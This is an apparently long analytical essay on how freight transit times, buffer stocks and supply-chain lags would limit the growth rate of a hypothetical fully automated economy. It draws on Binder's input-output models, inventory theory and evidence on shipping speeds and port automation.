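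So 70 crossings may be a fair measure of how many customs offices could cause a delay, but multiplying 70 by the duration of a typical trip would greatly exaggerate the total delay. Mileage is little better as a guide, because 25,000 miles takes about two days by air and 57 days on a ship at 16 knots.

### How buffer stock removes the wait

A factory in steady production takes parts from a buffer stock that its suppliers keep refilling, so it doesn't wait for the whole supply path each time it needs a part.

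Suppose a robot factory uses 100 motors a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each order takes 75 days to arrive. The factory expects to use 7,500 motors in that time. High and low days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over 75 days is 20 × √75, or 173 motors. To have enough 95% of the time, the factory needs a reserve of 1.64 standard deviations, or 284 motors. The general formula is:

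safety stock = k × σ × √L

Here k is the safety factor (1.64 for 95%), σ is the standard deviation of daily use, and L is the number of days an order takes. In the example, less than three days' worth of motors protects the factory from changes in demand during a 75-day wait.

This assumes that orders always take exactly 75 days. If the delivery time itself has a standard deviation of s days, and the factory uses μ motors a day, the formula becomes:

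safety stock = k × √(L × σ² + μ² × s²)

If s is 10.5 days, the World Bank's figure, the factory needs a buffer of 1,745 motors, enough for 17 days. Halving the variation in delivery time would reduce the buffer by about 840 motors. Halving the delivery time itself, with the same variation, would reduce it by only 12, though it would also reduce the pipeline stock.

*Strategic Safety Stock Placement In Supply Chains*, by Graves and Willems, shows how to find the cheapest places to hold buffers in a chain with several tiers. In their model, each stage promises its customer a delivery time. The stage's buffer has to cover its supplier's promised time, plus its own processing time, minus the time it has promised the customer. A stage needs no buffer if it promises a long enough wait, and a full buffer if it promises immediate delivery. In a single chain, the cheapest plan gives every stage either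 no buffer or a full one, a result that Graves and Willems credit to earlier work by Simpson. If a stage has several suppliers, only the longest of their promised times counts, as on a critical path.

If each stage of the same four-stage chain needs 20 days of production before its 40-day shipment, the full path takes 240 days. The standard deviation of daily demand is again assumed to be 20% of the average. A single buffer at the end of the chain would be worth 5.1 days of final output. Full buffers after all four stages would cost the same, because the parts upstream are cheaper but the chain needs more of them. The cheapest plan puts buffers after stages 1, 2 and 4 and costs 4.6 days of output. The user then gets each product immediately instead of after 240 days, although goods worth 80 days of output are still in transit.

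### Where buffers fail

Graves and Willems assume that demand stays below a chosen maximum. They suppose that a firm would handle any demand above it with some extraordinary measure, which they leave out of the model. A later version, *Optimizing Strategic Safety Stock Placement in Supply Chains*, also assumes bounded demand. Graves's (2005) slides, *Strategic Inventory Placement Model*, list further assumptions, including fixed processing times and no limits on capacity. An established product can nearly meet these conditions, but a new or rapidly growing industry often can't.

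Suppliers can't stock a part before it has been designed. If engineers in Texas change the shape of a motor's magnets, the magnets already in warehouses can't be used in the new design, and the first new motor has to wait for the whole critical path. Each prototype repeats that wait. Five prototypes, sent one after another by sea from Hefei, would spend a total of 220 days in transit.

Even when companies fly their prototypes, a small delay may become a large one. FedEx's *AI Semiconductor Logistics* warns that a company whose test wafers arrive late can miss its production slot and wait weeks or months for the next. FedEx has a reason to stress this because it sells fast delivery, but a container that misses a weekly ship also has to wait a week for the next one. New designs may also take longer to make, since fabrication is slowest when a process is new and speeds up as it matures, according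 to the ECIA.

The first plant of its kind is a similar case. A typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools and can take more than five years to become fully operational, Isaacs told the Senate committee. Manufacturers build many of these tools to order, so a buyer can't get a full set from stock. Crews can install the tools as they arrive, but the fab can't finish a chip until it has at least one of every essential type.

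Rapid growth empties buffers even when the product stays the same. Suppose the robot factory starts with its buffer of 1,745 motors and each day orders as many as it has just used, which is the ordering rule in Graves and Willems's model. The buffer runs out after about five months if the factory's use of motors starts doubling every year, and after 34 days if it starts doubling every month. In the monthly case, the first of the larger orders doesn't arrive until day 75.

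A factory that expects growth can order ahead. With yearly doubling it would need to order 15% more motors than it uses today, which is manageable, but with monthly doubling it would need to order 5.5 times as many. Suppliers earlier in a long chain have to allow for more growth. In the four-stage example, the first stage has to start work 240 days before the user receives the product, so it would have to make 1.6 times as much as the user needs today with yearly doubling, and almost 240 times as much with monthly doubling. Even with a good forecast, the supplier would need enough machines to make that much, and those machines would have to come from the same growing economy.

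### The bullwhip effect

Buffers can also make a supply chain less stable by adding to the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further a supplier is from the final user.

Suppose a factory uses 100 motors a week and every firm in the chain tries to hold four weeks of stock. The factory's use rises to 110. It now wants 440 motors in stock instead of 400, so that week it orders 110 to replace what it used and another 40 to enlarge the stock. The motor maker sees its orders rise from 100 to 150 and assumes the increase is permanent. It wants another 200 sets of magnets in stock, so it orders 350. By the same rule, the magnet maker orders enough alloy for 1,350 sets. Use rose by 10%, but orders three steps away are now more than thirteen times what they were. The next week the factory orders only 110 motors, and the motor maker, which now has too many magnets, orders none.

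Real firms average their orders over longer periods, which dampens the swings. But long delivery times strengthen them, because a firm has to cover more weeks of forecast demand with each order. By a standard result in inventory theory, if a firm forecasts random demand from the average of the last p weeks and waits L weeks for delivery, the variance of its orders is at least 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p² times the variance of its customers' demand. With a ten-week average, this factor is 5.6 for an 11-week delivery time and 2.5 for a five-week one. Each tier that forecasts from its customers' orders amplifies the swings again. Firms that share data on final demand avoid much of this amplification, and automated factories could presumably share it easily.

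Shortages encourage further overordering. Buyers who expect to receive only half of what they order may order twice as much, or place the same order with two suppliers, and cancel the excess later.

Shipbuilding shows how long such a cycle can last. *Navigating the Waves of Global Shipping* (Dunn and Leibovici, 2025) reports that orders for container ships rose from 1.06 million TEU in 2000–01 to 4.02 million in 2006–07, and that the average time from order to delivery rose from 8.5 quarters to 14. Ships ordered at the peak therefore arrived around 2010, after the financial crisis, when new orders had fallen by about 75%.

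### The chip shortage and port congestion of 2021

During the pandemic, some industries cut production and bought fewer chips while others needed many more, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) told the US Commerce Department. Carmakers were among those that cut orders. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, chip makers had already promised much of their capacity to other customers, and new chips take four to six months to make. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would reduce car production that year by 7.7 million vehicles, almost a tenth of the world's annual output. One missing part can do this much damage, but most of the loss came from a shortage of chip-making capacity, which faster ships would not have prevented.

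Port congestion at the time is better evidence on freight. Bai, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effects of Global Supply Chain Disruptions on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, measured it from the position signals of container ships between 2016 and 2025. Their algorithm used ships' headings to distinguish those unloading from those waiting, since ships at a berth line up with the quay and ships at anchor point in various directions. Between the second half of 2020 and the middle of 2022, the share of delayed ships rose from 28% to 37%, and the average delay from six hours to 14.

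The average wait rose by eight hours, which is little next to a 44-day trip, but ships waited two to three days at several major ports. These waits can add up because almost 80% of world trade travels indirectly, with an average of five port stops. Bai and colleagues calculate that waits of that length at four ports between Shanghai and Los Angeles would add eight to 12 days. Dunn and Leibovici also describe delays that queues didn't cause. The Chinese port of Fuzhou made ships from some countries wait up to 14 days before docking, and travel restrictions left about 400,000 seafarers stranded on their ships.

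The effect of late ships in 2021 is hard to separate from everything else that happened that year, because high demand also fills ports. Bai and colleagues used a statistical model of how congestion, output, prices and spare factory capacity move together. A shipping disruption and a loss of factory capacity both raise prices and lower output, but a shipping disruption leaves factories with spare capacity because they can't deliver all they could make, while factory closures make the remaining factories busier. They also assumed that congestion does not respond to changes in demand or factory capacity within the first month, because carriers fix their schedules in advance.

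They found that shipping disruptions caused a pronounced fall in inflation-adjusted American consumer spending and a lasting rise in prices. Spare capacity rose in the five countries that supply most American imports. They attribute the surge in American inflation from 2021 to mid-2022 largely to supply chain disruptions, and the fall in 2020 mainly to weaker demand.

The rise in spare capacity is the most relevant result because it suggests that factories were able to make goods that buyers wanted but could not get. The assumption about the first month is more doubtful because carriers do cancel port calls at short notice, as they did at Shanghai in the autumn of 2026. However, Bai and colleagues report that their results held up under different assumptions. Their estimates cover consumer spending and prices, and do not measure how much a shortage of machine parts slows factory construction.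 Research on such questions is still thin. The White House quotes a 2025 paper in which Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi write that systematic study of the macroeconomic consequences of disruptions "has remained largely elusive".

### The Red Sea diversions of 2024

Several European car plants, including Tesla's near Berlin, stopped production when ships began to go round the Cape of Good Hope. In January 2024 Volvo Cars stopped its plant in Ghent, Belgium, for three days because gearboxes were late. Suzuki stopped its plant in Hungary for a week while it waited for engines from Japan. These factories presumably had most of their other parts, but they couldn't finish cars without gearboxes or engines, so production had to wait for the last part to arrive. The stoppages ended long before the diversions did, because parts arrive at the usual rate again once a longer route has filled with goods.

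The detour added about nine days at sea, but most European car plants kept running because buffers, suppliers closer to home and some air freight covered the gap. It affected the economy as a whole far less than the disruptions of 2021 had. Bai and colleagues find only a mild rise in American inflation from 2024 onward. They attribute it mainly to supply chains, but do not separate the effect of the Red Sea disruption from other causes.

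## How much does transit time slow a self-reproducing economy?

Suppose an economy would double every month if each new machine could start work immediately. If each machine first spends 40 days in transit, the economy takes 52 days to double. The same delay lengthens a doubling time of 10.5 months to 11.4 months.

### The lag equation

In a simple model, the economy consists of machines that only make more machines. Nothing wears out, nobody consumes anything and materials never run short. Each working machine makes new machines at a rate of *a* per year. If every new machine started work immediately, the economy would grow at rate *a*, the no-lag growth rate.

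Now let each new machine spend τ years in transit first. The machines that start work today left the factory τ years ago, when there were fewer machines to build them. If the economy grows steadily at rate r, the number of working machines back then was e^(−rτ) times today's number, where e is about 2.718. New arrivals, as a share of today's stock, are therefore a × e^(−rτ) a year. That share is the growth rate, so:

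r = a × e^(−rτ)

With one doubling a year and a 40-day lag, e^(−rτ) is 0.927, which is why 927 tonnes arrived for every 1,000 shipped in the earlier example of a growing pipeline. The growth rate was fixed in that example, but here late arrivals slow growth, and slower growth leaves less in transit, so r appears on both sides of the equation.

The equation can be solved by repeatedly substituting each result back into the right-hand side. For a = 0.79 and a lag of 40 days, or 0.11 years, a first guess of 0.79, the growth rate without the lag, gives 0.724. Substituting 0.724 gives 0.730, and substituting 0.730 gives 0.729, after which the answer stops changing to three decimal places.

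The exact solution uses the Lambert function, W. W(x) is the number that gives x when you multiply it by e raised to the power of that same number. For example, W(2.718) is 1, because 1 × e¹ = 2.718. Multiplying both sides of the lag equation by τ × e^(rτ) turns it into rτ × e^(rτ) = aτ, so rτ is W(aτ) and:

r = W(aτ) / τ

Wear makes little difference. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year and the factories made enough extra to keep the no-lag growth rate at 0.79, growth with the lag would be 0.722 instead of 0.729, because the replacements would also spend time in transit.

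### From slow growth to fast growth

The table gives doubling times for three economies. A delay of 40 days is roughly one ocean trip, 80 days is the value-weighted delay of the four-stage chain in the previous section, and five days is a long truck trip or a flight with handling at both ends.

| No-lag growth rate (per year) | No lag | 5-day lag | 40-day lag | 80-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 10.5 months | 10.6 months | 11.4 months | 12.2 months |
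| 2.77 | 91 days | 95 days | 116 days | 137 days |
| 12 | 21 days | 24 days | 41 days | 56 days |

In the top row, each day of lag adds about 0.7 days to the doubling time. This holds for any economy whose lag is short compared with its doubling time, because r is then close to a × (1 − aτ). Forty days of freight add 27 days to the top row's doubling time, which is most of a year even without freight. In the bottom row, the same 40 days of freight add only 20 days, but that nearly doubles the doubling time.

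(For a chain with several stages, the average delay is slightly too optimistic at high growth rates, because the longest waits compound the most. With a = 12, the four-stage chain would double in 60 days instead of 56. With a = 0.79 the difference disappears in rounding.)

Better machines help less and less when the lag is long compared with the no-lag doubling time. Raising a from 12 to 120 would cut the doubling time from 21 days to two without a lag, but only from 41 days to 14 with a 40-day lag. Another tenfold increase would cut the no-lag doubling time to five hours, but the doubling time with the lag only to 7.7 days. At a = 120, cutting the lag from 40 days to five would help more than that, reducing the doubling time to 4.5 days.

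A 1% increase in a raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + rτ) per cent, and a 1% cut in the lag raises it by rτ/(1 + rτ) per cent. The two effects are equal when rτ is 1, or when the lag is 1.44 doubling times. In the economy that doubles in 11.4 months, they are 0.93% and 0.07%, so almost any improvement in the factories raises growth more than the same percentage improvement in freight. In the bottom row with an 80-day lag, the economy doubles every eight weeks and the two effects are about equal, so even at that speed, a given percentage improvement in freight helps only about as much as the same improvement in the machines.

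### What a good costs while it is at sea

While a machine spends one doubling time in transit, the economy doubles in size. The resources used to build the machine would also have doubled if they had stayed at work, so the economy in effect gives up two machines to get one. More generally, transit multiplies the resources the economy gives up for a good by 2^(transit time ÷ doubling time).

For a 40-day trip, the factor is 1.08 if the economy doubles every 11.4 months and 1.96 if it doubles every 41 days. Multiplying the no-lag doubling time by this factor gives the actual one, so 10.5 months becomes 11.4 months and 21 days becomes 41 days. The exponent has to use the actual doubling time. If the economy in the first section would double once a month with no lag, it would be 1.7 times as large when the motors reached Texas, not two and a half times.

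The same delay costs ordinary firms far less. At 5% interest, financing $1 million worth of machines for 40 days at sea costs about $5,500. The delay costs the equivalent of $83,000 in the economy that doubles every 11.4 months and $960,000 in the one that doubles every 41 days, though the freight charge could be the same in all three cases.

### Binder's model of American industry

A growth estimate for a real economy needs a measured value for a and must account for hundreds of industries with different lags. The most detailed attempt to do both is *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a four-part series by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving. Part 1 estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow using American production methods from 2017. Part 2 estimates how long today's economy would take to reach that growth rate, and Parts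 3 and 4 estimate how much the rate could rise with better methods.

The main data are the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses 398 industries and adds two, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres, to replace human workers. Other government tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Private firms hold about $27 trillion of this capital, and Binder adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants on which industry depends.

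Each industry's output then has three uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. Nobody consumes anything. If every industry grows at the same rate r, this gives:

x = Ax + Dx + rBx

The vector x lists each industry's yearly output. Per dollar of that output, A gives the materials and parts the industry uses up, D its replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. Only one mix in which every industry produces something satisfies the equation for any r, and its r is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. This r is an eigenvalue, known in economics as the von Neumann growth rate. Today's American economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow evenly at a high rate. In Binder's mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and primary metals make up 6.7%, compared with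 0.6%.

The growth rate depends on how many hours the factories run. At current hours it is 0.56 a year. If plants run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, it is 0.79, the rate in the top row of the table above. If they never stop, it is 1.26.

In the series, a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. That uncertainty in a is much larger than the effect of one ocean crossing on an economy that doubles about once a year. Binder's later summary article understates the effect of price, saying that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

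### Lags in the model

Binder adds lags by increasing the amount of capital that each industry needs. If a machine takes τ years to enter service, its cost in B rises by a factor of e^(rτ), which is the same as the 2^(transit time ÷ doubling time) above. Because the growth rate r is also what the model solves for, the computer finds it by repeated guessing, as in the one-sector example. The measured cost of capital already includes some of the cost of waiting, because investors charge interest while a factory is being built. Binder ignores this because interest rates are far below the growth rates in the model.

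Part 1 has only two lags, one for structures such as factory buildings and one for everything else, which Binder calls equipment. The table gives the annual growth rate for each combination of the two.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
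| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

An equipment lag of 0.10 years is about 37 days, close to one ocean trip. This lag alone lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.75 and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 11.1. The one-sector equation gives a rate of 0.73 for the same lag because it applies the lag to everything, not just equipment. A half-year lag for structures alone lowers the rate to 0.68.

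A much simpler formula comes within 0.01 of every number in the table:

r × (0.6 × e^(rτₑ) + 0.4 × e^(rτₛ)) = 0.79

Here, τₑ is the equipment lag and τₛ is the structure lag. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are fitted to the table, not taken from Binder, but readers can use them to try other lags without the full model.

Binder chooses one month for equipment and six months for structures as realistic lags. After an allowance for costlier mining and energy, these lags lower the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 per year, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

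### Separate lags for production and shipping

Part 1 leaves out most of the freight in a supply chain. Its lags apply only to finished capital goods, so a machine takes time to reach the factory, but the ore, steel and motors that went into it arrive instantly.

Binder corrects this in Part 3 by giving materials and parts their own lags, which combine the time to make them and the time to ship them. Capital goods have a construction time, and some industries need extra time to bring a finished plant into service. Most manufactured goods take one to three weeks to make. Steel takes three days, aluminium a week, and advanced chips 90 days.

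For shipping time, Binder assigns each good to one of seven types of transport, including local trucks, bulk rail and road freight, pipelines, air and ocean. Binder bases this on the main way the good is shipped according to the Commodity Flow Survey, a federal survey of US freight shipments.

With separate lags for each industry, growth is 0.68 a year. Binder compares this with 0.63 from the Part 1 method, using lags of 1.2 months for equipment and six months for structures, but the table in Part 1 gives 0.66 for those lags. The gap is small either way, so using separate lags for each industry hardly changes the result at this speed.

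Transit time matters more when the economy grows faster. Part 3 also removes things that exist only for human workers, such as offices. Such an economy would grow at 1.15 a year without lags and grows at 0.88 with them, so lags now reduce the growth rate by almost a quarter, compared with about a seventh before. Binder then adds better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and older production methods that use more labour and less capital, which brings the central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

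Those faster results assume that AI also shortens the lags. Most production cycles take a third as long, and shipping becomes 1.3 to 3 times as fast, depending on the type of transport. With speedups in that range, a 40-day ocean trip would take 13 to 31 days. An economy with a no-lag growth rate of 12 would then double in 29 to 37 days instead of 41, if ships, ports and customs could speed up that much.

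### A model without oceans

Binder treats the United States as a closed economy that exports nothing and makes everything it needs by American methods. If a factory in the 2017 data bought motors from China, the model replaces them with motors from an American supplier. It assumes this replacement is costless and instant, and it leaves out the time needed to ship goods across the Pacific.

Part 3 brings back some ocean freight as one of the seven types of transport, but probably not much, because it assigns each good the transit time of its main type of transport in a domestic survey. A motor shipped across an ocean and then trucked from a California warehouse to Texas would appear to travel only by truck.

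This choice is reasonable because Binder's aim is to find the highest growth rate that known production methods allow. The series therefore gives a good estimate of growth when nearly all the suppliers are in one large country, but not for a supply chain like that of the robot factory in Texas.

Binder also calculates growth rates for 17 other countries, again treating each as a closed economy, and most fall between 0.4 and 0.7 a year. The data come from the OECD's Inter-Country Input-Output tables, which record what industries in one country buy from industries in another. Attaching a shipping time to each of those purchases would be the natural way to measure how ocean freight affects growth, and it would require little change to Binder's method for handling lags.

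The fitted formula gives a rough estimate. Binder's lags are one month for equipment and six months for structures. Adding 40 days to both, as if all machines and building materials now came from overseas, lowers the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.63 and raises the doubling time from 12.5 months to 13.3. Supply chains with several ocean crossings would slow growth more. But for an economy that doubles about once a year, Binder's conclusion still holds, since leaving out ocean shipping overstates growth only slightly.

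### Order backlogs and the chip dispute

Binder counts the time it takes to make a good, but not the time its buyer waits in the order queue. A power transformer takes about three months to build, so its lag is three months, however long the backlog. Ships take 12 months and airliners take nine to 12.

This is right for steady growth. An order in a queue ties up no steel, machines or robots, unlike a finished transformer on a ship, because work on the order hasn't started. The queue slows growth only when something else has to wait for the transformer, such as a completed factory without electricity. Firms that expected the wait could order earlier, and if the economy grew evenly, transformer makers would expand as fast as their customers.

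Chips are a harder case. One reader of Part 1 argued that production of the most advanced chips could limit the whole expansion, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to do that, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The reader was not convinced, because more spending might not be enough to expand such an industry so quickly, and the limit might appear only after several doublings.

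Binder's argument works well at one doubling a year. If a chip takes 100 days to make, the economy grows by 21% in that time, so the fabs have to start chips 21% faster than they finish them. An economy can manage that because chips are such a small part of its capital. At one doubling a month, the fabs would have to start chips almost ten times as fast as they finish them.

The lag for the fabs themselves is longer, and a long lag on even a small share of capital can still slow growth substantially, because the effect grows exponentially with the length of the lag. In the one-sector model, if 1% of all capital had a lag of two years and the rest had none, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.76. With a lag of five years, it would fall to 0.64, as much as in Binder's table when all equipment is delayed by half a year. The effective lag for a fab is shorter than its construction time, since builders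 don't use all the materials on the first day. Still, Binder's reply depends on fabs taking two or three years to build rather than five or more.

It also depends on robots being able to build them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum post, doubts that a weaker kind of AI, one that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, would do much for chip production. The post and Binder could both be right, since Binder assumes that machines do the physical work as well. Binder has conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

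### Freight compared with construction

Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days instead of the usual year or two, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could cut construction to three to six months. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because the first materials sit idle until the building is finished and the last are used almost immediately. The lag is therefore about a year for a two-year project, nine times as long as a 40-day trip, but about 46 days for a three-month project, which is nearly the same as the trip.

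Freight delays also affect more goods than construction delays, which hold up only structures. Slow shipping can hold up machines, materials and the robots that put up the buildings. The following table compares the two kinds of delay using the fitted formula. Equipment always has a one-month lag for domestic transport and installation.

| Structure lag | Extra freight | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
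|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.76 | 10.9 months |
| 6 months | None | 0.66 | 12.5 months |
| 6 months | 40 days on everything | 0.63 | 13.3 months |
| 2 months | None | 0.73 | 11.5 months |
| 2 months | 40 days on everything | 0.68 | 12.3 months |

With a six-month structure lag, construction adds 1.6 months to the doubling time and ocean freight adds 0.8. Shortening the lag to two months reduces construction's contribution to about half a month but leaves freight's unchanged. Construction therefore slows growth more than freight today, but freight would slow it more if robots become as good at building as Binder expects and the suppliers stay overseas.

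Both delays matter less if the economy consumes part of its output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. At that pace, a 40-day trip reduces the value of the goods by less than 5%.

### Energy systems that double in weeks

Part 4 of the series comes closest to the bottom row of the first table. Binder asks how fast an energy system could reproduce if engineers designed it only to reproduce quickly. The design uses iron-air batteries, power lines 1,000 km long and thin plastic solar panels that last only a year. Nobody yet makes the type of solar cell in these panels on a large scale.

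Such a system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build another one. Including the energy to build the factories, it could double in 13 days with no lags, or in 16 days with the time needed to process materials and build the plants. This limits how fast the economy could grow, and other industries could well be slower, possibly including vehicles, robots and chips, which Binder says need longer supply chains.

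The 16-day figure is for factories that are all in one place. Binder then adds transport and other dead time to each link in the supply chain. Most of the energy passes through two or three links between the mine and the finished system, so a ten-day delay per link adds up to 20 to 30 days. Even with 12 days per link, all the designs Binder considers double within about a month.

Trains and trucks can deliver within 12 days, but an ocean trip takes more than three times as long. At 40 days per link, the total lag would be 80 to 120 days. With a no-lag doubling time of 13 days, the one-sector equation then gives a doubling time of 44 to 56 days. That is still extremely fast, but freight would account for more than two-thirds of it. Halving the energy needed for the panels would shorten the doubling time less than finding a nearby supplier would.

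### The first doubling

In the analysis so far, every industry grows at the same steady rate. The United States could not start that way, because it has far too few factories for machines and metals. In Part 2, Binder calculates how quickly it could build them, using 71 broader industries and requiring that living standards never fall below today's. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply.

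If the economy reinvests up to half its output and new capital starts work at once, utilities take 2.6 years to double. They take 4.3 years if all capital has a half-year lag, and 5.8 years if the lag is one year. A one-year lag therefore adds about 3.2 years to the first doubling. At that rate, 40 extra days of freight would add about four months, compared with less than one month added to a doubling in steady growth.

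The delay is longer because the first doubling requires several rounds of investment. Before the country can double its power plants, it needs more factories for turbines and transformers. Those factories need machine tools, and the machine-tool makers first need more machine tools. If the goods for each round cross an ocean, each round adds another voyage to the delay.

Part of the delay arises because Binder starts with nothing in transit, so no new capital would come into service in the first 40 days. In reality, ships would already be carrying machines on the first day, and accounting for them might bring the delay closer to three months than four. But Binder also holds net exports constant and has American factories supply all the additional production, so the model includes no extra ocean freight. An economy that bought its first machine tools from Japan, Germany or China would have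 to wait for them to arrive, though it might still grow faster, since those countries already have the factories that the United States would need to build.

Order backlogs also matter more in this period. The industries that must expand the most, such as machinery and metals, are also where a sudden rush of orders would create the longest queues. A half-finished power plant waiting two years for a transformer is idle capital, but Binder's lags include only the transformer's three months of manufacturing time. After the first doubling, the economy has more of the right factories and grows faster. With the half-year lag, the second doubling of utilities takes 2.3 years instead of 4.3.

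## Could ships, ports and borders become much faster?

Binder's faster growth estimates assume that shipping becomes 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which would cut the 44-day trip from Hefei to Texas to between 15 and 34 days. Adding up the fastest times already achieved somewhere for some steps, and optimistic estimates for the rest, gives about 14 days. But every step would have to go well on the same trip, and a faster ship would account for only five of the 29 days saved.

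### The cost of a faster ship

A ship that goes twice as fast pushes aside twice as much water each second and gives that water twice the speed, so it meets about four times the resistance. Power is force times speed, so the engine needs about eight times the power. But the faster ship arrives in half the time, so it burns only four times the fuel. In general, for a speed v and a distance D:

power ∝ v³

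fuel per voyage ∝ v³ × D/v = D × v²

The table applies this to a voyage of 10,000 nautical miles, with power and fuel relative to a ship at 16 knots.

| Speed (knots) | Days at sea | Engine power | Fuel for the voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 17 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 33 | 13 | 8.8 | 4.25 |

The bottom row is probably too favourable, because at high speeds a ship also makes larger waves, and its resistance rises faster than the square of its speed.

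The American company Sea-Land began putting eight 33-knot container ships into service in 1972, shortly before the price of oil quadrupled. The US Navy bought all eight in the early 1980s to carry military equipment. FastShip, a Philadelphia company, later planned to cross the Atlantic at nearly 40 knots with ships driven by water jets. It never raised enough money to build one and went bankrupt in 2012.

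Ordinary container ships have become slower. Many of those built in the 2000s could sail at 24 or 25 knots, but carriers began "slow steaming" to save fuel, first when oil was expensive and then when trade collapsed in the financial crisis. FreightWaves' *Alphaliner*, an article from around 2010, describes 20 to 22 knots as normal slow steaming and 17 to 19 as extra-slow. By then, 78% of services between Asia and Europe and 53% of those across the Pacific were slow steaming.

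Even the extra-slow speeds of that period would be fast today. The research firm Alphaliner found that the average container ship slowed from 15.58 knots in the last quarter of 2025 to 15.22 in mid-April 2026, according to ENGINE's *Costly bunker fuel puts brakes on boxship speeds* (2026). The conflict with Iran had made fuel more expensive. Slowing down by that much adds about nine hours to a Pacific crossing and, by the square rule, saves 4.6% of the fuel.

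Carriers also slow down when they have too many ships, because a slower weekly service needs more of them. A 35-day round trip takes five ships, and a 42-day trip takes six. Knowler (2023), in *‘Super’ slow steaming makes a comeback as surplus capacity builds*, reported that carriers were slowing ships to absorb spare capacity, and that average speeds in April 2023 were 3.4% lower than four years earlier.

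When ships are scarce or routes become longer, carriers can speed up again. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reported that ships from Asia to northern Europe were 21.7% faster in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the same months of 2018. Most were avoiding the Suez Canal, where UNCTAD (2025) put tonnage in early May at about 70% below the 2023 average. The route round the Cape of Good Hope is about a third longer, so at 2018 speeds it would add 32% to sailing time. The extra speed would have cut that increase to about 9%, while using almost twice as much fuel per voyage as in 2018.

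### When higher speed pays for itself

A fast-growing economy would have more reason to pay for speed. Suppose a ship carries 8,000 TEU of cargo worth $40,000 per TEU, or $320 million. At 16 knots it burns 70 tonnes of fuel a day, at $700 a tonne. Going at 24 knots instead would save almost nine days on the 10,000-mile voyage and cost about $1.6 million in extra fuel.

At 5% interest, those nine days are worth about $400,000, so the slower voyage is cheaper. In the economy that doubles every 11.4 months, they are worth $5.6 million. At these prices, sailing at 24 knots pays for itself once the economy grows by about 21% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. This calculation leaves out the cost of the larger engine, which favors the slower ship, and the extra voyages a faster ship can make in a year, which favor the faster one.

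So 24 knots is a reasonable speed to assume for ships carrying machines and parts in a rapidly growing economy, provided that fuel doesn't become much more expensive. The Pacific crossing would then take 10 days instead of 15. Not all existing ships could go this fast, because many built since slow steaming began have smaller engines.

Ore carriers can't speed up as much, because they have blunt hulls and modest engines. Few can go much faster than 14 or 15 knots. The average bulk carrier sailed at a record low of 10.7 knots in early 2025, according to Clarksons Research figures reported by India Seatrade News. At that speed, the voyage from Brazil to Qingdao takes 44 days, compared with 32 days at 14.5 knots.

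### What automated terminals have achieved

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026) describes the world's largest automated container terminal, where one control system directs 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles. Its fastest crane can handle over 60 containers an hour, and the city says the terminal is about 30% more efficient than traditional operations.

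Qingdao's automated terminal handled 26.1 containers per crane-hour when it opened in 2017. Xie (2021), in *Automated port moves cargo at record speed*, reported a record of 52.1 in August 2021. The terminal reached 62.62 while unloading one ship on 22 May of a later year, according to Port Technology's *Qingdao Port’s automated terminal breaks container handling record*. Both articles give the records in TEU, in which a 40-foot container counts as two. The cranes have more than doubled their speed if the articles actually mean containers, but if they mean TEU, the latest record could represent as few as 31 lifts an hour. Either way, a record set on one ship is weak evidence of the terminal's usual speed.

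Broader comparisons are much less favourable. A study by the OECD-linked International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). A port's size, location and organisation mattered more than automation. At the time, 53 terminals had some automation, most of it in the container yard, and none had fully automated its quay cranes.

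ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency* summarises a study by the Spanish research centre CENIT, which also found that recent research and industry data suggested lower productivity at automated terminals, though the researchers expected future technology to help. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis write in their textbook that expected productivity gains of up to 30% "remain unfulfilled".

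The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 34 ports, terminal operators and other organisations for *Port Infrastructure* (2024). Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Rain and fog can block the automated equipment's sensors, and people have to step in when something unexpected happens. Operators were more positive about software that tracks containers and lets trucks through the gate faster. The GAO found too few studies and too little data to draw broad conclusions.

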